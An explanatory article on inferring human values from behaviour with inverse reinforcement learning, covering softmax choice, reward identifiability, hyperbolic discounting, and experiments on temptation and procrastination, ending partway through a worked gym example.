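# Modeling weakness of will and bias when inferring values from human behavior

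## How values are inferred from behavior, and where rationality is assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what someone values from what they do. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a machine learning method that trains a program to collect as much reward as possible. IRL works backward from behavior to find the rewards that would explain it. Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades under other names, and cognitive scientists use similar mathematics to describe how people guess one another's beliefs and desires.

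Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is appealing partly because some tasks are easier to watch people do well than to describe with a numerical reward. The economists Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Stuart Russell and others have also proposed IRL as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. For that purpose, it matters a great deal that people do not reliably act on their values. They act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and put off work they care about. An IRL method needs some assumption about how values turn into actions, and if the assumption leaves out a human failing, the method can easily mistake the failing for a value.

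### From rewards to behavior

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. *States* are the situations a person may be in, and *actions* are what the person can do there. A *transition rule* p(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a driver, the states are positions and orientations of the car, the actions are movements of the controls, and the transition rule describes how the car responds. A *reward function* R(s,a) represents how much the person values taking action a in state s as a number. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

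To get from rewards to a policy, one first works out how good each action is once its consequences count too:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of reaching s′ and continuing from there. V depends in turn on the Q-values of later actions, but the equations have a single solution. Applying the formula repeatedly to any initial guess at V converges to that solution, because each round reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size.

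A perfect maximizer takes the action with the highest Q in every state. That is awkward as a model of data, because such a person would do the same thing every time the same state came up. Real people in the same recorded state do different things, and a model that gives probability zero to something a person actually did cannot fit the record at all. Most work therefore assumes *softmax choice*, also known as Boltzmann or noisy rationality:

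π(a|s) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,b)), with the sum over all available actions b

Better options get higher probability, and errors become rarer as the stakes grow. The parameter α sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. Choice is random at α = 0 and approaches perfect maximization as α grows. If the person will keep choosing this way, V becomes a smoothed maximum, V(s) = (1/α) log Σ exp(αQ(s,b)).

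A rule of this sort, which turns a reward function into a policy, is a *behavioral model*. An IRL method inverts it.

### Inverting one choice

The inversion uses Bayes' rule. The analyst begins with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability that a person with those rewards would have made the choices on record:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁|s₁) × π_R(a₂|s₂) × …

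Here π_R is the policy that the behavioral model assigns to someone with reward function R. Suppose a diner orders soup over curry, and the choice affects only the meal. The analyst considers three candidate reward functions, assumes they are equally likely beforehand, and sets α = 1. Under the first candidate, soup is worth 3 and curry 1, so the probability of ordering soup is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

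| Candidate reward function | Chance of ordering soup | Probability after one order of soup |
|---|---|---|
| Soup 3, curry 1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Soup 2, curry 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Soup 1, curry 3 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The last column is each chance divided by the total, 1.5. A second order of soup would raise the first candidate's probability to about 0.75.

Two features of this calculation reappear in every larger one. First, only the difference between the values of the meals matters, so a candidate with soup at 103 and curry at 101 would have scored as well as the first. Second, the diner's behavior is evidence about values only under an assumption about how well the diner chooses, which the analyst supplied here through the softmax rule and the value of α. With α = 0.25, which describes a much more careless diner, the same order of soup raises the first candidate's probability only to 0.41.

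### The economists' version

Economists call the basic idea revealed preference. Someone who takes one option when another was available shows that they prefer the first. Economists developed *dynamic discrete choice* models for choices whose consequences unfold over time. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choice to sequences of choices.

In these models the person always takes the best action, but the reward has two parts: R(s,a), which the analyst can describe, and a shock ε(a), which only the person sees, such as a sudden craving for curry. If the shocks are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the softmax formula gives exactly the probability that a given action is best, and the spread of the shocks corresponds to 1/α. IRL researchers derived the same formula by giving the agent a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability,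 of its policy and finding the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus. Both approaches give the same choice probabilities and the same equations for V. Rawat and Rust conclude that a leading method, maximum causal entropy IRL, is nearly isomorphic to dynamic discrete choice with extreme value shocks.

These approaches share the softmax formula but explain irregular behavior differently. In the economists' interpretation, the diner who orders curry for once has made no mistake, because curry really was the better meal that day. In the entropy interpretation, the diner likes some variety for its own sake, an assumption Rawat and Rust find hard to motivate. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats the unusual order as an error. Whether a departure from the usual choice counts as irrational therefore depends on the modeler's interpretation, not on the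 softmax formula.

Researchers in the two fields also use the inferred rewards for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict behavior under untried policies. One team estimated the preferences of Danish car owners, who face some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The team then simulated a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax and found that most citizens would gain, revenue would rise, and emissions would fall. IRL researchers mostly want to build systems that act well. An early study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a holdout sample. A team working with Google Maps has since inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application in the real world. Working at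 this scale does not relax the assumption of rationality, and Rawat and Rust report that there is relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of people who optimize imperfectly.

### What stays ambiguous for a perfectly rational person

Suppose the behavioral model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, so that the analyst knows π(a|s) for every state and action. Even then, the data would not single out one reward function, which means that the reward function is not *identified*.

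Some of the slack is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice. For a perfect maximizer, neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. For a softmax chooser, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling α, so the scale of the rewards is known only if α is. (A perfect maximizer's behavior is also compatible with rewards of zero everywhere, because then every action is optimal.)

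A more troublesome ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward function with

R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The person now receives extra reward for moving into a state and an offsetting penalty for acting there. Every Q-value in state s falls by the same amount, h(s), so the ranking of actions and the softmax probabilities do not change.

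An example shows how different the rival reward functions can be. Someone decides each evening whether to cook or order in. Cooking is a chore worth −2, but it leaves leftovers for the morning, which are worth 5. Ordering in is worth 0 and leaves nothing. With γ = 0.9, cooking has a total value of −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, and a softmax chooser with α = 1 cooks on 92% of evenings. If h is 10 for a morning with leftovers and 0 for every other state, the shaped reward function makes cooking a pleasure worth 7 and leftovers a burden worth −5. The total value of cooking is still 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5, so the person still cooks on 92% of evenings.

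Setting the reward for each action to (1/α) log π(a|s), which is log π(a|s) when α is 1, fits any softmax behavior. In the example, this gives cooking −0.08, ordering in −2.58 and the leftovers 0, so the gap between the two evening options is 2.5, as it should be. This trivial reward function is the true one after shaping with h equal to V, and it describes a person who cares only about the present act. Many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted person, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

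Cao and colleagues' first theorem characterizes the ambiguity fully. For a softmax chooser in a single environment and any function v of the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n degrees of freedom. They say the ambiguity arises because Q combines immediate reward with preferences over future states, and behavior in one environment isn't enough to separate the two.

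The ambiguity does not matter while the environment stays the same, because all the candidate reward functions predict the same behavior. Their predictions differ if the refrigerator breaks and cooking no longer leaves anything for the morning. Under the true reward function, cooking is then worth −2, and the person cooks on 12% of evenings. The shaped reward function still makes cooking worth 7 and predicts it practically every night, while the trivial one still predicts 92%. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car with rewards inferred from city traffic. If the inferred rewards mix up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car may do well in the city and fail on country roads.

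An analyst who sees the same person cook on 92% of evenings before the refrigerator breaks and 12% after can discard both rivals. In a second theorem, Cao and colleagues show that two environments are enough to fix the reward function up to a constant, provided that their transition rules or discount factors differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain the precise condition. A rival survives only if one potential explains it in the first environment and another explains it in the second. Usually no such potentials exist, because there is an equation for every pair of state and action and only two unknowns per state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the related case of several experts who share a reward function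 but differ in their environments or discounting. In practice the two environments need to differ substantially, because when they are nearly identical, a small error in estimating the policies can become a large error in the rewards.

Economists can rarely change their subjects' circumstances, so they more often assume a value for the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. For example, a study of readers of serialized fiction set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly, but its predictions for new circumstances may fail without warning.

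All of this assumes that the behavioral model is known. The theorem about two environments requires that the person respond to the broken refrigerator as a softmax planner would, that they correctly understand what has happened to the leftovers, and that the analyst already know α. If the rule connecting values to behavior is unknown, observing the person in a second environment is not enough to infer their values. An impossibility theorem shows that behavior alone cannot separate a person's values from their rationality.

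### Random error and systematic bias

Softmax choice allows only for mistakes that scatter around the best option and average out over many observations. When there are two options, the one with the higher Q has a probability above one half for any α above zero.

People often make mistakes that recur in a predictable direction, called *systematic biases*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. If he smokes on 19 occasions out of 20, a softmax model with α = 1 fits this behavior by assigning smoking a utility log 19, or about 2.9, higher than abstaining. The model accurately predicts a 95% chance that he will smoke next time, but it wrongly implies that he values smoking more than abstaining. Adjusting α cannot correct this, because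 a softmax chooser never takes the worse of two options most of the time. More observations of him smoking would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Such errors are hard to catch because nobody observes values directly, so an algorithm's inferences can only be checked against actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small flaws elsewhere would make it score lower than the model that gets the person's values backward.

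One might answer that the smoker's conduct shows what he really values, whatever he says. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held a similar view about moral judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare thought that people's actions reveal their principles, and that someone who can do what he claims he ought to do, but doesn't, does not sincerely think he ought to. Hare explained apparent exceptions as either psychological inability or lip service to other people's standards. His view is consistent with revealed preference, but it has trouble explaining ordinary lapses. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert cut to give each diner one, perhaps against his own principles, without losing control of himself. Hare's view also would not make the simple model of the smoker correct in every case. If the smoker truly cannot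 stop, a model that lists abstaining among his available actions is wrong about his situation, and inferences about his values based on it will be wrong too.

### Two accounts of weakness of will

Acting against one's own judgment of what is best is traditionally called *weakness of will*, or akrasia. Donald Davidson defined it in 1970 as intentionally doing one thing while believing that an alternative is open and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. But he also held that people want most what they judge to be better, and that when they act intentionally they do what they want most, which together seem to make weakness of will impossible. To resolve this, he distinguished judging that an option is better relative to all the reasons one has considered from judging outright that it is better. The weak-willed person makes only the first judgment, as a detective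 may grant that the evidence points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect did it. Michael Bratman objected with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says plainly that it would be best to abstain and seems to have judged this outright, but he keeps drinking.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia and defines it as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to withstand contrary desires that the person expects to feel later. Someone who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to is akratic but not weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he repeatedly resolved to stop eating it and failed each time. Abandoning a resolution is not weak-willed when it is reasonable, as when someone who resolved to go without water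 for two days, just to see what it feels like, drinks after one. Holton originally offered this definition as the everyday meaning of the phrase but has since retreated from that claim. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May report experiments on ordinary usage and conclude that the everyday notion is looser, with several factors affecting when people apply it.

The formal models come closer to Holton's account but capture only part of it. The most prominent is hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward rises steeply as the reward gets near. In the morning, a smoker who discounts this way prefers to get through the evening without a cigarette, but when the evening comes he prefers to smoke. Holton himself describes the smoker's shifting preferences in these terms. As in his account, an earlier plan gives way to a later desire, but the model has no resolutions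 distinct from preferences and no standard for when it is unreasonable to change course. Davidson's conflict is harder to find in the model, because when the smoker lights up he is doing what then seems best to him, apart from some softmax noise, and the model contains no simultaneous judgment for the act to violate. The conflict reappears only if the analyst treats one of the smoker's valuations as his real judgment, as Evans and colleagues do when they count the undiscounted rewards as the person's preferences and the discounting as a bias. That choice is reasonable, but it is an assumption the analyst makes, not something inferred from the smoker's behavior.

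## Inferring what a hyperbolic discounter wants

An analyst who treats a person's undiscounted rewards as their values can use hyperbolic discounting like any other behavioral model. The model needs a curve that discounts delayed rewards and an account of how well people foresee the curve's effect on their later choices.

### Why preferences reverse

In the simplest curve, k = 1 and a reward d days away gets the weight 1/(1+d). Someone with this curve who is offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If both dates move back by 30 days, the person compares 100/31 ≈ 3.23 with 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and prefers the $110. This preference reverses as the dates approach. Setting 100/(1+d) equal to 110/(2+d) gives d = 9, so the person is indifferent when the $100 is nine days away and prefers the $100 once it is closer than that.

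The preference reverses because the ratio between the two rewards' weights changes as they get closer. With k = 1, one extra day of delay halves the weight of a reward available now but takes only 1/32 off the weight of a reward 30 days away. Under exponential discounting, an extra day reduces the weight by the same fraction at any distance. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online tutorial by Evans, Stuhlmüller and two coauthors, works through the same offer with a discount factor of 0.95 per day. On day 0, the $100 is worth about $21 and the $110 about $22. On day 30, they are worth $100 and about $105, so the agent prefers the $110 on both days. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), only exponential discounting has this consistency, and reversals in experiments are an important reason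 to think that the hyperbola fits people well.

Hyperbolic discounting has a long history outside machine learning. George Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* (2001) uses it to explain temptation, procrastination and the ways people bind themselves in advance. David Laibson brought a simplified version into economics in 1997, and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 how behavior depends on whether people foresee that their preferences will reverse.

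Many measurements of hyperbolic discounting come from choices about money, and *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an economics working paper, acknowledges that critics doubt whether such choices measure time preference. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly and found that each person's discounting varied systematically, so giving each person a single fixed k is a simplification.

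### Naive and sophisticated planners

The discount curve alone does not determine what someone will do over a series of choices, because the best action today depends on what the person will do tomorrow. A *naive* agent assumes their later selves will weigh outcomes as they do now. A *sophisticated* agent knows that each later self will apply the steep part of the curve to whatever is close at that time.

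Evans and colleagues build both types from one pair of equations. They write the reward function as U and call its values utilities:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d+1)]

C is the softmax choice rule. The delay d is the number of steps between the present and the action being considered. EU is the utility of that action, discounted for its delay, plus the expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1. The expectation E is over the next state s′ and the next action a′. When the agent actually acts, d = 0. If k = 0, the agent does not discount.

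The types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent draws it from C(s′, d+1), as if the later self would still measure delays from today. The sophisticated agent draws it from C(s′, 0), the rule the later self will actually use. Both evaluate the results with today's discount weights, so a sophisticated agent can correctly predict a later choice and dislike it. Even with this foresight, it may give in if every route leads past the temptation.

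### The walk to the restaurant

The main example is a walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In the tutorial's version of the map, one donut shop is four steps from the start and the other is five. The cafe is seven steps away by a route that passes the farther donut shop, and nine by a route that avoids it.

Each restaurant has an immediate utility, which arrives with the meal, and a delayed utility, which arrives one step later. Suppose the donut has an immediate utility of 10 and a delayed utility of −10, while the cafe has an immediate utility of −10 and a delayed utility of 20. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 10 and the donut 0. Suppose also that k is 1, walking takes no effort, and α is large enough that noise hardly matters. At the start, taking the short route to the cafe is worth −10/8 + 20/9 ≈ 0.97. The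 other values are calculated the same way.

| Destination | Value from the start | Value from the corner by the farther donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 0.33 | |
| Farther donut shop | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Cafe, short route | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| Cafe, long route | 0.82 | |

Alice is naive. At the start she prefers the cafe and expects to keep preferring it, so she takes the short route. Four steps later she reaches the corner, where the donut is one step away and the cafe is three. She now values the donut more, so she goes to get it instead.

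Beth has the same utilities and the same k, but she is sophisticated. She predicts that she would choose the donut once she reached the corner, so she values the short route at 0.24 from where she stands, instead of the 0.97 she would assign to reaching the cafe that way. The long route is worth 0.82, so she takes it and gets to the cafe. If someone closed the long route, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, because a donut at 0.33 beats a slightly later donut at 0.24. An observer who saw only that trip would conclude that she loves donuts.

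The example depends on splitting each restaurant's utility in two. If each had a single utility, which arrived with the meal, and k were still 1, Beth would have to value the cafe more than twice as much as the donut to prefer it when the cafe is nine steps away and the donut four, since the weights are 1/10 and 1/5. At the corner the weights are 1/4 and 1/2, so she would still prefer the cafe and could walk past the donut shop without a detour. Only a k above 1 could produce her detour. With the utility split, a donut has positive utility now and negative utility a step later, so its appeal rises sharply when she is close to it. *Getting Rational Now or Later*, a forum summary of O'Donoghue and Rabin's work, describes the same asymmetry. Indulgence brings immediate rewards and later costs, while the tasks people put off bring immediate costs and later rewards.

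### From the path back to the person

The analyst sees only the path. Evans and colleagues describe a candidate person by five things: the utilities U, the beliefs p(s), the discount constant k, the noise parameter α, and a type Y, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. They then apply Bayes' rule to the whole bundle, θ, and not only to the rewards:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

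The prior P(θ) treats the five components as independent, each uniform over a bounded range. Evans and colleagues wrote the planners as short programs in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic inference, and scored every combination on a grid of values. Adding another bias requires changing the planner's program but not the inference procedure.

Under the model, the two main explanations for Alice's path are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe above the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by so much that she could have resisted the donut at the corner. With the donut's utilities and k as in the table, the cafe's delayed utility must then lie between about 14.3 and 20.8, which puts the cafe's total value between 4.3 and 10.8. So her lapse is evidence that she prefers the cafe, and it also gives a rough idea of how strongly.

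Alice passed up the nearer shop, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem against the simpler reading that she just wanted a donut. In the tutorial's map, the farther shop is only one extra step away. If each step lowers her utility by c, a donut lover who doesn't discount picks the farther shop over the nearer one with odds of roughly e^(−αc) to 1. Those odds are close to even unless c is large compared with the noise. Whether her choice suggests temptation therefore depends partly on how much the analyst assumes she dislikes walking.

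Beth's path constrains her utilities and her discounting jointly. If she cared little for the cafe, she would have gone directly to the nearer donut shop. If she valued it highly relative to k, she could have taken the short route safely. For example, with k = 0.5 and the utilities above, the cafe is worth 2.67 at the corner and the donut 1.67, so the detour is unnecessary. The model therefore gives high probability to combinations in which k and the value of the cafe rise together, but doesn't identify a single value for either.

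### Adding false beliefs

Beth's detour also runs past the noodle shop. Suppose the shop is closed and the analyst doesn't know whether Beth knew this. She may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and carried on to the cafe.

To allow for this, Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution p(s) over possible states of the world, such as whether each restaurant is open. When the agent makes an observation o, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, p(s|o) ∝ p(s)p(o|s), where p(o|s) is the chance of observing o in state s. It then averages expected utility over the states it considers possible. The agent also takes future observations into account when planning, so a person may walk toward a shop partly to find out whether it is open. The agent reasons correctly from what it observes, and its errors come from its initial beliefs.

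Beliefs and utilities now have to be inferred together. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, the best explanation for her path is that she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her path isn't evidence of whether she likes noodles, because she would have walked the same way regardless. The same walk could therefore come from a misinformed noodle fan, a cafe fan who was avoiding donuts, or someone who chooses very noisily.

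### Learning from last-minute work

Procrastination shows more clearly what an analyst loses by leaving out discounting. In the tutorial's example, a person has about ten days to do a task. Doing the task lowers the person's utility by 1, the reward comes a day later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1.

Suppose the reward starts at 4 and the person is naive, with k = 2. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 ≈ 0.33, while working tomorrow looks like it is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 ≈ 0.45. The person puts the task off, intending to do it the next day, but the next day waiting looks better again. After eight days of waiting, the task can't be put off any longer. Working is now worth −1 + 3.2/3 ≈ 0.07, which is better than never doing the task, so the person does it.

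The tutorial compares two models for inferring the person's preferences from this behavior. The first assumes a softmax planner who doesn't discount. The second also allows for naive discounters with various values of k. With two days left, the first model makes it almost certain that the person doesn't think the task is worth the work, and gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do it at the last minute. Under the second, that probability is about 0.2, which is still low because some of the possible people it includes don't care about the task and others discount so steeply that they would never start.

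When the person does the work after all, the first analyst now concludes that the reward is well worth the effort and that the person is extremely noisy, since they missed a good option day after day. As with the careless diner, it will then learn little from the person's other choices. The second analyst raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

The correction is smaller when the person never follows through. In slides on their work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then does nothing for a week. Each day the promise is outstanding slightly lowers the person's utility, so a planner who doesn't discount and whose choices contain no noise would either do the work promptly or never promise. An analyst who allows for discounting infers that the person values helping somewhat more than an analyst who doesn't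 would infer, but both estimates are low. Allowing for a bias doesn't justify assuming that the person had good intentions.

### Three experiments with human judges

These inferences could still be wrong, so Evans and colleagues tested them against human judgment. They assumed that people are good at working out one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one for Alice's path and one for Beth's. Participants knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that pointed to a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations of the new path on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice were temptation by the donut, a wish for variety, a preference for donuts, and the cafe being too far. Those for Beth were avoiding temptation, a wish for variety, a liking for the walk, and a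 wish to try the noodle shop. Temptation ranked first for Alice, and avoiding temptation ranked first for Beth. The researchers did not plant the idea of temptation, because they took the options from explanations that people in a pilot study had written unprompted. But the earlier trips had largely revealed the walker's preference, so the experiment tests how people explain a lapse when they already know what the walker likes, which is easier than inferring what the walker likes from the lapse.

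In the second experiment, participants saw a single path, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the walker was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one participants explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. In Alice's case the two donut shops could now differ in quality, and in Beth's the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other," and matched the first three to settings of the model. For example, one participant wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location," which they modeled as the walker assigning a probability below 0.15 to the nearer shop being open. They modeled the mistaken belief that the noodle shop was open as a probability above 0.85.

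People and the model agreed on the three leading categories, but this is weak evidence because the only other category was a catch-all. More interestingly, false beliefs and plain preferences scored above temptation. Evans and colleagues explain this by noting that temptation accounts for the behavior only within a narrow range of utilities. In the worked example, if the cafe's delayed utility could be anything from 0 to 40 with equal probability, only about a sixth of that range would send a naive Alice down her path. A preference for the farther shop's donuts explains her path over a wide range of values. Bayesian inference penalizes an explanation that works only under special conditions. The earlier trips in the first experiment had removed much of that penalty by making a preference for the cafe likely from the outset. With 31 participants, a category that drew a third of the answers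 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

The third experiment comes closest to the practical problem. Fifty participants watched one walker on three trips and judged whether the walker preferred the cafe or the donut chain. The walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and attributes the cafe trip to noise. The full model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the cafe, and a higher one if the analyst initially considers high noise less likely. Of the participants, 54% judged that the walker preferred the cafe.

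The 54% result is too close to an even split to support Evans and colleagues' description of it as a majority that agrees with the model. If each participant gave one answer, 54% is 27 people out of 50, and 50 coin tosses produce 27 or more heads about one time in three. The paper gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of this size. The usual 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide, running from about 40% to 68%.

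The closeness of 54% and 0.59 is not very informative either, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every participant had reasoned exactly like the model and reported the likelier answer, all 50 would have said the cafe. The figures should match only if people answer at random in proportion to their confidence, which the experiment didn't test.

The result does count against the view that people judge preferences only by how often each option is chosen. If participants had picked whatever the walker chose most often, nearly all of them would have said donuts. Even if a third had said the cafe, to match its share of the trips, the observed 54% would be about three standard errors too high. So many people seem to consider more than frequency, but it remains unclear whether most do and whether their reasoning matches the model.

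Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that the model's inferences or the judges' are correct. The walkers were drawings, so they had no real preferences to recover. If people hold a mistaken folk theory of temptation and the model is built on the same theory, their inferences could agree perfectly. Evans and colleagues recognize this problem, and their priorities for further work include more realistic settings and alternatives to human judgment as the standard.

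### Fitting real behavior

Some recent work fits more humanlike planners to real human behavior, but uses a close relative of this model that replaces hyperbolic discounting with limited foresight. According to the tutorial, a planner who looks only a few steps ahead also favors short-term rewards, revises the plan at every step, and mispredicts their own future choices.

Short foresight can distort inferred values just as discounting can. In another of the tutorial's examples, a person chooses repeatedly between chocolate and an untried option, and never tries the latter. The untried option has a 0.3 probability of always yielding champagne, worth 20, and otherwise always yields nothing. An ideal planner with T choices left would avoid it only if chocolate were worth at least 6T/(0.3T + 0.7), because a bad try loses only one chocolate, while a good one leads to champagne every time afterward.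 This threshold is 9.2 with two choices left and 16.2 with ten. For someone who looks only one step ahead, it is always 6. An analyst who assumes ideal planning could therefore greatly overestimate how much a shortsighted person likes chocolate.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) applies the idea to people playing two real-time games. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a highway. The method learns one reward function and several planners, each of which adds up that reward over a different window. The windows were 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for the pedestrians and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for the drivers. Each planner uses a learned estimate of the value of what happens after its window. A separate component learns how much weight to give each planner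 in each situation, so the same person can be modeled as looking far ahead on an empty road and only a little way ahead in traffic.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on maps and traffic scenarios held out from training. Its top prediction matched the participant's action 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes full foresight. Measures of inferred foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which suggests that the planners capture something about the people and not only about the games.

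These are choices by real people, which the restaurant study lacked, but they are less informative about values. Kim and colleagues report that the reward function they recovered is consistent with the one the standard method finds, so in these games a more realistic planner improved the predictions without greatly changing the estimate of what people wanted. That may be because crossing a road safely and quickly involves little conflict between present and future selves. A smoker or a procrastinator would be a harder test, since the choice of planner can reverse the values inferred from their behavior. There are also rival formal accounts of temptation, including the pair of decision systems in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018).

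Economists have found that naive and sophisticated people can be harder to tell apart than Alice and Beth. In one standard savings problem, which Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) discuss, the two types save exactly the same amount. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) studies people who underestimate their own bias toward the present and attribute their lapses to other causes. In many stable situations, such people come to predict their own behavior well. A test that relies on accurate self-prediction will therefore classify them as sophisticated, but they still misunderstand why they act as they do and give in to that bias more than a truly sophisticated person would.

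## What the choices of a time-inconsistent person leave undetermined

Even if an analyst knows exactly how someone discounts the future, knows whether that person foresees their own lapses, and has unlimited records of their choices, many different reward functions would still fit those choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, works out which ones. That requires first deciding what choosing well means for a person whose preferences reverse, and there is more than one reasonable answer.

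### Resolute, naive and sophisticated policies

Skalse and Abate illustrate the possibilities with the example of a gym. A person at home can buy a membership, worth −1, or stay home, worth 0. At the gym, they can exercise, worth −16, or go home, worth 0. If they exercise, they then enjoy benefits worth 30. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

From home, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than leaving. A naive person therefore buys the membership and leaves without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees this and stays home, because an unused membership is worth −1.

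Skalse and Abate also describe a *resolute* person, who ranks whole plans at the outset and keeps to that ranking whatever they come to prefer later. This person joins and exercises. That looks like strength of will as Holton understands it, except that the later wish to leave does not tempt them at all. Resolute people can also act differently in the same state. For example, a resolute person who chooses at the outset between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later compares discounted values of 2 and 3/2, and takes the 2. One who reaches the same choice two steps into a plan compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits for the 3. An analyst who doesn't know when the plan began could mistake this difference for random error.

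Under exponential discounting, preferences never reverse, so resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are all optimal policies. The three can differ under any other discount curve, as they do in the gym example.

To get behavioral models that can fit real data, Skalse and Abate apply the softmax rule to each type's action values. The person makes random errors when acting but plans as if they will make none later. The environments are *episodic*, meaning every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate need a condition like this because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a plan in an endless environment could have infinite value.

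### Rival rewards at the gym

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 5 that potential shaping, which changes a person's rewards without changing their behavior, is possible with any discount curve. For any choice of one number per state, some other reward function lowers the value of every action in each state by that state's number, as a naive person calculates value, and another does so for a sophisticated person. By Theorems 6 and 7, these are the only reward functions that fit a softmax chooser of either type. Unlike in the exponential case, there is no simple formula for them, so one has to build each by working backward from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate do not determine the exact set of alternatives for the resolute person, whose choices depend on elapsed time.

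The gym example shows how much the person's choices leave undetermined. The alternative rewards in the table are not from Skalse and Abate's paper, but they follow its method.

| | Original rewards | Rival rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 19 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Joining compared with staying home, for a naive person | +1 | +1 |
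| Exercising compared with leaving, for a naive person | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, without discounting | +13 | −7 |

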